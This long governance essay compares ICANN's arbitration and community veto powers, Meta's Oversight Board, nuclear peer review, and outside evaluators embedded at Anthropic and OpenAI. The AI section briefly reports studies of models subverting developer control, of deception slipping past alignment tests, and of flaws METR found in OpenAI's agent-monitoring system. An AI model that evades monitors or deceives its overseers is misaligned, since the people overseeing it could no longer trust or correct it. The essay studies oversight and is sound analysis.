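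Others defend the process by pointing to rules that changed. The clearest example is the scope of the IRP. The version that DotConnectAfrica used covered only actions of the board. The text that ICANN (2016) adopted on 27 May 2016 covers a wider range of "disputes", including those over staff conduct, and the bylaws now commit ICANN to treat decisions as binding. DotConnectAfrica could have used these rules to challenge the evaluation that ended its bid for .africa, but they came months too late. The .africa case had exposed the gap, but ICANN rewrote the rules as part of the package it needed for the US government to approve the handover, so nobody can say whether the finding alone would have led to the change. The Amazon ruling set a precedent that the board must make its own judgment when governments advise it. After the Namecheap ruling, the board asked whether clearer rules would help,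 but this has not yet led to a new rule.

Bekele's charge is too sweeping, because four claimants got the outcome they wanted and later applicants have better rules. But it fits the cases in which ICANN most wanted to keep its decision. The bylaws let a claimant go to court if the board rejects a finding. As Namecheap's lawsuit shows, the board's safest course after losing is therefore to accept every finding, pay the costs, consider the recommendations at length and keep its decision, which leaves a judge with nothing to enforce.

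Changing the rules to let panels cancel decisions would help, but a decision's effects are hard to reverse once others have built on it. The process has had the most leverage when it stopped ICANN from acting. ICANN held .web back for years because a complaint was pending, and Altanovo kept its bargaining position throughout. Namecheap, which filed eight months after the contracts were signed, never had a bargaining position. Timing matters even more in outside reviews of AI companies, because the release of a model's weights cannot be undone.

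## Outside evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

ICANN's arbitrators hear a complaint only after ICANN has made its decision, sometimes years later. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside researchers work inside the company while it is still training and testing models, when a warning could still prevent harm. These embedded evaluators have some or most of an employee's access, and they publish at least part of what they find. But the company can disagree with their conclusions and carry on, so they have less formal power than ICANN's arbitrators, whose ruling that ICANN broke its bylaws is at least binding on that point.

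People who want more than this distinguish evaluators, who examine a company and report on it, from supervisors, who can also order it to change something or to stop.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are aligned, meaning that the models pursue the aims their developers intended. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

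Anthropic published the details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

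METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories set beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may then say publicly that Anthropic had something removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

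These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review done under an older agreement, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic did not block or redact the review, but whether readers saw it was up to Anthropic.

Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. METR comes close to that standard. For an assessment from August to October 2026, it took no payment from Anthropic and accepted only free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, with less access and narrower rights to publish than METR. Accenture's role seems hard to reconcile with the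 rule about financial dependence, because since December 2025 it has had a joint business group with Anthropic that sells Claude, Anthropic's model, to large companies.

Gyges thinks METR fails the test too. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would normally have to withdraw from an audit. The objection has some force, but few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most who do have worked, studied or lived alongside people at AI companies. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude everyone competent to evaluate the models.

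### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge, but OpenAI's announcement on 16 November was narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with an agreed task and the access OpenAI thinks the task requires.

Apollo Research has the broadest brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's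 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to check how well the company's own alignment tests catch deception and similar faults.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, is an investor in Goodfire.

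OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI staff tell its assessors, such as that a team skipped a safety test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish information that only an insider would volunteer.

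OpenAI also has some control over when assessors publish their findings. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on principles that included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers have long given software makers the same kind of delay, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. The delay makes less sense for a finding that the public might want to know about before a release, such as a model's tendency to deceive.

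AI safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but he welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything and it picked credible partners. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser pledge than Altman's, in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents the programme as honouring that accord.

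| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, much like employees; SecureBio and Accenture have less | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who pays | METR took no fee for its August to October work, only free use of models | OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests |
| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw the access | The pilots run out, Transluce's after six weeks and Apollo's after four months |
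| Who can edit or delay a report | Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information from METR's reports but cannot block them | OpenAI can ask for redactions and for time before publication |
| Who outside can stop a training run or a release | Nobody | Nobody |

### What the evaluators have found

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months before it had desks at the company. Every few months, Anthropic argues in these reports that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that the longest section, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, raised Anthropic's own rating of the danger from "very low" to "low".

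Anthropic argues there that the models probably cannot do serious harm without anyone noticing, and that the faults it knows about are unlikely to cause much harm. It considers a severe hidden fault that affects everything a model does very unlikely, and it thinks its safeguards have a fair chance of catching one if it exists.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of that argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the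 public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

So METR relied mostly on the first layer, which gets weaker each time Anthropic trains a better model. An agreement that risk is low "because the models are not yet good enough" won't hold for long, and as models improve, the case for low risk will depend more on the parts of the argument that METR found least convincing. The review was also fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the broad access that METR's embedded team now has.

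METR had that kind of access for a second review, of the section on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report, so the company both sets the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it.

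The dispute was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". After eleven weeks of work, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

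METR could publish that conclusion, but not most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. METR noted that readers would have to depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If that is right, publishing them would have sped up the race that the evaluators were there to worry about. But Anthropic also has the most to gain from secrecy, and nobody outside the company and METR can judge how far the redactions prevent a faster race and how far they protect Anthropic's own interests.

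### Whether the findings changed anything

The reviews have changed company reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report did not support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Similarly, in March METR reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the published one to follow the second.

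There is no public report that Anthropic delayed, changed or cancelled a release or a training run because of anything METR found. After the August report, METR agreed with the company's overall verdict on both subjects, so Anthropic had less to reverse. But METR had also called the supporting argument inadequate, and a company could reasonably be expected to do more in response than improve the drafting. Similarly, in ICANN's arbitrations, the board accepted findings about its procedure but kept its decision.

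OpenAI provides the better example of a change in practice. METR also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, OpenAI said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of its most capable models. When METR's test began, OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI may have planned the extension before METR arrived. If the test did prompt it, an outside evaluator changed OpenAI's practice, but on a matter where their interests were the same, since OpenAI does not want its agents to escape its notice either.

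A harder test would come if a finding made a company lose money or a lead over its rivals, but no such case is known so far. The embedded arrangements began only in October and November, and Apollo will probably not finish before the spring of 2027, so they are still untested as a check on what the companies do. But they have already been useful as a source of information. The first large exercise of this kind, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave outsiders a view of models that the companies had not released.

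### The case for supervisors

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that laboratories have been offering evaluation and calling it supervision. They propose a contract with a pooled fund, fixed steps for raising a concern, and an official outside the chief executive's control who could stop certain actions. The arrangements of late 2026 differ from the proposal on all three points.

The pooled fund does more to address who can end the contract than who pays. METR already takes no fee from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke, at its own discretion, any authority METR has over the company. Even an honest evaluator in this position may be cautious, because one report that the company considers unfair could end its access, and with it the public's only independent view. OpenAI can end an evaluator's access by letting a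 pilot expire. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which will limit their freedom to have no outside reviewer.

The steps for raising a concern matter because an evaluator may find something alarming months before publication. The contract's deadlines are meant to prevent that delay. OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution. Anthropic's evaluators can talk to whomever they like and can write up incidents. Neither company has given an outside body the authority to make the final decision.

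The third element is the power to stop, and here the comparison with banking weakens the case of the companies that make it. Examiners who work inside the largest American banks are employees of the Federal Reserve or another federal agency. The bank cannot remove them, and their agency can give it orders. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size, and it kept the limit in place until 2025. METR has a desk and a laptop at Anthropic, as an examiner has at a bank, but no authority behind it could give Anthropic such an order.

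The companies argue that accountability has to start with information. Anthropic says it wants to answer to the public for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see all of it and report their conclusions. Amodei also called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. No laboratory will pause on a rival's word alone, but it might if someone both trusted had checked the rival's claims. On this view, METR does not need the power to stop anything, since its reports would allow companies to hold one another to an agreement and governments to enforce one.

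This is a good argument for having evaluators, but a weaker one for relying on them alone, because the agreement they are supposed to verify does not yet exist. McCandlish's reason for redacting METR's evidence is plausible, but it suggests that a company is least willing to show what its rivals would most need to see.

Giving evaluators the power to stop work also has drawbacks. Engineers may talk less freely to someone who could halt their project than to someone who will write about it in four months. Anyone with the authority to stop a training run would also share the blame for the runs that went ahead. And supervisors with power often fail to use it. By the Federal Reserve's own account, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as comparable banks. Its supervisors could have acted but were too slow. METR has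 been quick and blunt, which is useful, but it had no power to intervene.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board, a private outside body that can review and overrule its decisions about what people may post. The board has taken cases since October 2020. Its roughly twenty members include former judges, journalists, law professors and a former prime minister of Denmark.

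Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it cannot revoke. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta therefore can't cut the board's budget in response to an unwelcome ruling, a protection that no AI evaluator has. The board still depends on Meta, though, because the money will eventually run out and no other company contributes.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts. If it decides that Meta wrongly removed a post, Meta must restore the post within seven days unless that would break the law, and must apply the ruling to identical posts where it can. The board may also recommend policy changes. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days but may reject them.

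Meta has obeyed the board's binding rulings but has followed its advice less consistently. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to take down a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. It complied with the order but declined the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months.

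The best-known case fell between the two. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but it objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. It had also refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about how its design choices had affected the spread of Trump's posts. The board can rule on a post, but it depends on the company for the facts around it. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to get such facts.

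In December 2025 the Oversight Board reported that Meta had acted on about three quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. Many were modest, such as telling users which rule they had broken. Meta decides larger policy questions for itself. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without asking the board first. Three months later the board criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying what it had done to assess their effect on human rights, but Meta kept the changes.

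The board was still at work in January 2026, when it took up its first case about a permanent account ban. After five years, it is a real check on Meta's decisions about single posts but a weak one on anything that affects Meta's business. That record suggests an AI company might accept a panel with the final say on whether a customer deserved to lose access, since the company would give up little. A final say on releasing a model would be unlike any power Meta has given its board.

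### Why peer review worked for nuclear power

The American nuclear industry went further, in response to an accident. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of about twenty people, many of them on loan from other plants, spends a couple of weeks at a site. They watch operators at work, interview staff and read maintenance records. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5 and discusses it with the company's chief executive. It does not publish the grades, but the other chief executives learn at its annual meeting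 who has done badly, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from the industry's view that another serious accident anywhere might close every plant in the country. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. The companies could also be frank with one another, because most were then regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

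INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut plants down. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, INPO had warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about its management for years without much result. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to Philadelphia Electric that its conduct was an embarrassment to the industry, and early in 1988 the company's chairman and president both left. The plant did not restart until 1989. Private pressure removed the managers only after a public agency had closed the plant and every month of delay was costing the company money.

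In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the commission had missed it. American plants have still become much more reliable since 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, although better equipment and the commission's own rules also contributed.

AI companies have some of the same incentive to police one another, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model would bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete much harder than the utilities did, and each would like to see its rivals' methods. That rules out inspection teams borrowed from competitors and is one reason for relying on nonprofits such as METR. AI companies also have no equivalent of the commission, and no insurer that charges them more after a bad report.

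INPO could keep its grades secret because a regulator with the power to close a plant could see its reports. METR has no such regulator to inform, so it can put pressure on Anthropic only by publishing. Each redaction therefore weakens METR's influence more than secrecy weakened INPO's.

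## Community vetoes over ICANN's budgets and bylaws

ICANN's Empowered Community can cancel a decision the board has already made about a budget, a plan or the bylaws, a power that no evaluator inside an AI company has. The community has never used this power. Only one of its five participants, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual internet users, is on record as asking the others to join a challenge. It asked in 2025 and 2026, and none of them joined.

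### How the community would reject a budget

ICANN's financial year starts on 1 July. Staff must submit a budget to the board at least 45 days earlier, and ICANN must publish a draft for comment before the board approves it. ICANN's secretary then notifies the five participants. That notice starts the period for a veto, which Annex D of the bylaws divides into four stages. The dates below apply to the 2026–27 budget, for which ICANN counted 11 May 2026 as the date of notice.

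1. For 21 days, until 1 June, any individual may ask one of the participants to oppose the budget. That participant must accept the petition and notify the others within the same 21 days. Its reasons must rest on a significant issue that somebody raised during the public comments.
2. The participant then has seven days, until 8 June, to find one other participant that supports the petition. If it finds none, the process ends and the budget takes effect.
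3. If it finds one, ICANN holds a public forum within the next 21 days, by 29 June. Directors and ICANN's finance chief are expected to attend. The forum decides nothing, but the petitioner and its supporters can withdraw if they are satisfied with what they hear.
4. The participants have another 21 days, until 20 July, to support the rejection, object to it or abstain. Silence counts as abstention. The budget is void if at least four of the five support the rejection and no more than one objects.

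The limit on objections has no effect on budget rejections, because four participants must support them, which leaves only one to object. It can block the rejection of an ordinary bylaw change, which needs only three supporters, because the other two participants might both object.

The four stages take 70 days, but in 2026 ICANN gave notice only 51 days before the financial year began. Two participants, one petitioning and one supporting the petition, could therefore have delayed the budget by about three weeks, even if the final vote had upheld it. Rejecting a budget requires four participants.

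### The caretaker budget

If no budget is in force on 1 July, the board must adopt a temporary one, which the bylaws call a caretaker budget. ICANN's finance chief bases it on current operations, following principles in Annex E. Suppose the community rejected a budget because it included a new regional office. ICANN would keep paying and hiring staff, running its existing offices, holding meetings already planned, and funding the ombudsman and the arbitrators who hear complaints. It could not open the new office or hire people for it. It would also have to postpone nonessential travel and, in most cases, new agreements with governments.

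Rejecting a budget would therefore not shut ICANN down, whereas a missed appropriation can shut down parts of the US government. The caretaker budget stays in place until the board approves a new budget that the community doesn't reject. The board has to consider the community's reasons, but the community cannot write or amend a budget itself.

The caretaker budget that applies during a dispute makes the veto safer to use but also weaker. The veto should work well against spending on a new project, because ICANN cannot start it while the dispute lasts. It would do less against a programme ICANN already runs, since the caretaker budget starts from current operations and must honour existing contracts. The board can also pay unforeseen expenses outside any budget if this is necessary to fulfil ICANN's mission, meet its legal obligations or protect it from harm.

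The budget for the IANA functions goes through the same four stages separately. If the community rejects only ICANN's general budget, the revised version can't change the money set aside for the root zone and the other registers. The community can therefore dispute ICANN's spending on travel or new offices without putting the internet's root at risk.

### Which changes need consent

The community's other powers have different thresholds. In every vote in the table, no more than one participant may object.

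| Action | Needed to reach a forum | Final support | Who gains if participants stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or a plan | One other participant | Four | The board |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | One other participant | Three | The board |
| Make the board reconsider a decision | One other participant | Three | The board |
| Approve a change to a Fundamental Bylaw, or a sale of ICANN's assets | Nothing, since the board needs consent | Three | Opponents of the change |

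BTW Media gives the threshold for an asset sale as four supporters, but Annex D says three.

An ordinary bylaw change takes effect unless a coalition of Empowered Community participants rejects it, but a Fundamental Bylaw change needs a coalition's approval. The bylaws bar the Empowered Community from proposing amendments, so its participants can only respond to changes that others propose.

The Fundamental Bylaws include the community's own powers, the rules for arbitration, and the reviews of the IANA functions. They leave out section 4.6, which requires regular reviews of ICANN's accountability, the security of the domain name system, and the service that shows who holds a domain name. The working group that wrote these reviews into the bylaws left them among the bylaws that the board can change unless the community objects. Both of ALAC's petitions concerned these reviews.

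### The record up to 2023

The Address Supporting Organization (ASO), the address registries' body, tried to use one of its powers before ALAC did. In late 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, planned to sell the registry for .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, and the sale needed ICANN's consent. The ASO does not usually involve itself in domain names, but on 27 December 2019 it asked to inspect ICANN's records on the sale, including board minutes. Any one participant may make such a request without support from the others. In its letter, ASO (2019) said it wanted to find out whether it might soon need to use its community powers. Domain Incite's *ASO uses super powers to demand ICANN turn over .org buyout docs* took this as a hint that the community might try to stop the sale.

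ICANN refused the Address Supporting Organization's (ASO) request for information. Deerhake (2020), in *Address Supporting Organization information request to ICANN*, told the country-code council in February that the ASO had "attempted" to exercise its right of inspection. The right is so narrow that ICANN can easily refuse a request. It covers board minutes and accounting records that concern ICANN as a whole, but not the details of one part of its work. ICANN may also refuse a request for legally privileged papers, or one that it thinks has a commercial or political motive. A participant that disagrees can appeal to the ombudsman or the board, ask for reconsideration, start an arbitration, or petition to recall the directors. The board blocked the sale a few months later, which removed the reason for the request.

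The right of inspection is the clearest example of a community power that is a check in name only, because a participant invoked it and ICANN itself refused. Drazek and colleagues state that the community had used none of its contested powers by September 2022. That is true of the five participants acting together, but one had tried to use this right on its own.

In other years the board met less opposition. In May 2022 it approved a change to the rules for the country-code registries' body, and the NRO (2022), which coordinates the regional internet registries, told its members that they had 21 days to petition against it. As of that September, Drazek and colleagues knew of no challenge. In 2023 the board asked for consent to change the Fundamental Bylaws on reviewing the IANA functions and separating them from ICANN. The participants held a forum and approved the change, according to BTW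 Media, citing ICANN's log of letters for that year.

### The 2025 petition over postponed reviews

ICANN's bylaws require community volunteers to review its accountability and transparency every five years. The third review finished in 2020. The board postponed the fourth by a year in 2024, then indefinitely on 19 May 2025, and told the chief executive to work on a new system of reviews in the meantime. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, reported that ICANN had still not carried out all the recommendations from the third review. Volunteers, most of whom have day jobs, were also short of time for another one.

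ALAC objected that the board was breaking the bylaws and taking over a job that belonged to the community. On 19 June, ALAC petitioned the other participants to join a formal request that the board reconsider. NRO's *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* (2025) lists three decisions ALAC challenged: the delay, the order to design a new review programme, and the plan for consulting the community, so far as it affected the accountability review. The other participants had until 10 July to respond. Murphy thought the governments' committee was ALAC's most natural ally and the generic-names body the most likely to object.

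No participant joined, and the petition lapsed. Writing for the country-code registries' council in *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request*, Reynoso (2025) explained that they had refused because reviews kept starting late, before ICANN had dealt with the results of earlier ones, and this "vicious cycle" was getting worse. The council wanted ICANN to assess the number, scope and workload of all its reviews before starting another. It had told the board much the same in April, a month before the board acted.

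Even if others had joined the petition, it could have led only to a request for reconsideration, which the directors who had postponed the review could have rejected.

### The 2026 petition against a bylaw change

By 2026 ICANN had missed the deadlines for three of its required reviews. On 3 May the board approved an ordinary bylaw change, Article 27.6, that suspends the duty to hold them. The suspension lasts 12 months, and ICANN can extend it once, to a total of 24 months, if the community supports the extension or ICANN is acting on the community's proposals for a new system. If no new system emerges, the old reviews must restart in a fixed order.

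ALAC accepted a petition against the change on 1 June, a day after the deadline that ICANN's staff had first announced. The petition was in time only because the staff had noticed an error in their count and added a day. According to ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), the change would allow a 24-month pause, followed by 90 days to get started and a year of work, which would put the next accountability report in September 2029, nine years after the last one. ALAC also objected that the board was rewriting a duty only after failing to carry it out, and was more interested in the revenue it expected from new top-level domains. In its April public comment, however, ALAC (2026) had agreed that the accountability review could start up to 90 days after the pause ended.

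In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, Zuck (2026), the committee's chair, invited the other participants to join and suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". This is reasonable, because a breach puts some pressure on ICANN and an amendment removes it. None of them joined by the 8 June deadline.

The generic-names council voted on 7 June not to support the petition. Chew (2026), in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, reported that several groups on the council agreed with some of ALAC's points, but not enough to vote for it. Chew also forwarded the reasons of the trademark owners and lawyers, whose own request for reconsideration ICANN had dismissed two years earlier. Most of those who expressed a view shared ALAC's concerns in principle, but they preferred a pause with an end date to an open-ended breach and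 feared that a rejection might delay the reviews further.

The country-code council also declined on 7 June, after a special meeting. It gave no detailed reasons, but a member had reminded colleagues of their earlier position. They had thought the bylaw change unnecessary but were happy to go along with those who wanted it (Disspain, 2026, *ALAC Rejection Action Petition Notice*). The address registries asked for opinions on their regional mailing lists. According to NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026), nobody there wrote in support of the petition, so the registries did not join. ICANN's log records no reply from the governments' committee, which Murphy had expected to support ALAC.

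ALAC complained in its 2026 petition that the other participants had dismissed its first petition "without explanation". The country-code registries, at least, had given their reasons in a letter. But the bylaws don't oblige participants to explain why they stay out, and a user reading the official notices would learn only that no support had arrived in time.

Meanwhile, the board also needed consent for two changes to Fundamental Bylaws on reviews of the IANA functions and the committee that monitors them for the registries. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* reports that the changes included longer intervals between reviews. In July four participants, including ALAC, approved both amendments, and the governments' committee abstained.

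Whether ALAC was right about the pause depends on what replaces the old reviews. ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026), published on 25 June by a group drawn mostly from the community, would keep an accountability review every five years. The community, not the board, would decide whether to defer it, and any deferral would need a stated reason and an end date. That would answer ALAC's main complaint. But at least five of ICANN's supporting organisations and advisory committees would have to agree on a review's topics before it could start, and the draft sets no deadline for this. The new system would need further bylaw changes, so the community would have another chance to reject them.

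### How likely four out of five is

Suppose each of the five participants independently supports rejecting a budget with probability p. The probability that exactly four support it is 5p^4(1 − p), since any one of the five could be the one that doesn't. The probability that all five do is p^5. The chance that at least four agree is therefore 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5.

The table gives the result for three values of p. It also shows the chance if the governments' committee always abstains, so the other four must all agree (p^4), and the chance of finding three supporters to reject an ordinary bylaw change.

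| Chance that each participant supports | Four of five | All four, if governments abstain | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 19% | 6% | 50% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% | 84% |

The last column gives the chance if participants who don't support the rejection abstain. If they all object instead, three supporters are not enough, because two objections block the rejection. The chance then falls to the figure for four of five.

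Given these numbers, a budget rejection is unlikely unless most of the community feels strongly. If each participant has an even chance of supporting a rejection, the rejection fails about four times in five. A committee that habitually abstains makes rejection even harder, and governments tend to abstain when they cannot agree on a position.

But the participants are not independent. Their interests often conflict, which makes a joint rejection less likely. For example, a cut that pleases registries may take travel money away from volunteers. A scandal, however, would push all five toward rejection. Suppose that in nineteen years out of twenty each participant has a 10 percent chance of supporting a rejection, and in the twentieth a scandal raises it to 90 percent. The average is 14 percent, for which the formula gives a 0.2 percent chance of rejection a year. The actual chance in this example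 is 4.6 percent, almost all of it from the year of the scandal. The threshold therefore makes the veto nearly useless for ordinary disagreements but quite strong against misconduct that everyone can see.

The formula also leaves out the early stages, where both of ALAC's petitions stopped. If each of the other four had a 30 percent chance of joining, a single petition would find no supporter about 24 percent of the time, and two independent petitions would both fail about 6 percent of the time. The two petitions were part of one dispute, so the 24 percent figure is fairer. The other four may therefore have been more willing to act than the record suggests.

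### Deterrence or paralysis

The petitions of 2025 and 2026 provide a partial test of two explanations for why the powers have gone unused. Drazek and colleagues attribute this to deterrence, while Rosenzweig attributes it to paralysis.

The record on budgets gives little support to the idea of paralysis. A participant can file a petition without anyone else's agreement, and ALAC has shown that it will file without allies. In May 2026 the bylaw change, two budgets and a five-year plan were all open to challenge. *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (Wheeler, 2026), written for the ICANN staff who assist the community, records a petition against the bylaw change and none against the budgets or the plan. Wheeler (2025) also recorded none against the previous year's budgets and plan. The simplest explanation is that no participant objected to the budgets strongly enough to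 file, although some may have thought that a petition needing four supporters was hopeless.

The refusals of June 2026 are harder to classify. Seven days is very little time for volunteer-run bodies to respond. The ccNSO, the country-code registries' body, gave its members three days to comment and held its council meeting on a Sunday, by video because no room was free at the venue. Even so, three of the four participants consulted their members and answered in time, so the community was not paralysed. The generic-names groups and the country-code registries had considered the matter and preferred the board's course.

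The address registries are a better example of paralysis. They asked whether anyone supported the petition, heard nothing, and took the silence as a reason to stay out. Under such a rule, a participant joins a challenge only if its members already care about a subject outside their own work. The procedure also depends on ICANN's staff, as Rosenzweig complained. Staff track the deadlines, draft the community's official letters and send them if nobody objects. But their correction of the deadline in 2026 helped ALAC, so there is no sign of abuse.

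The community's powers did not deter ICANN from delaying its reviews. ICANN was openly in breach of its bylaws, and the board first prolonged the delay and then changed the rule. Drazek and colleagues could reply that the board knew the community would not use its powers against it, since the country-code registries had asked for a pause before the board acted. If so, those powers keep the board within what most participants will tolerate but do little for a minority, even when the bylaws support its position.

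Evidence that would separate the two explanations is easy to describe but mostly out of public view. Deterrence would gain support from:

- a draft budget or bylaw that the board changed after its advisers warned of a petition;
- a petition that found a second supporter and ended at the forum because ICANN gave way;
- a higher rate of concessions to public comments on budgets and bylaws, where the community has a veto, than on registry contracts, where it has none.

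ICANN's staff went ahead with the contracts for .com and .org although most of the thousands of comments opposed them, and no similar case involving a budget is known. This is slight evidence that the veto deters staff from overriding objections to budgets, but budgets may simply attract less opposition because they seldom cost thousands of people money directly.

The case for paralysis would be stronger if records showed that most participants wanted to reject something but missed a deadline, could not pay for advice, or waited for one another. Participants keep such records in their archives and mailing lists, many of which are public, so a researcher could check. Evidence from the board is harder to find. ICANN publishes the board's minutes, but the bylaws let it leave out legal matters, which probably include any warning about a petition. The 2020 refusal suggests that a participant who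 asks for more information might not get it.

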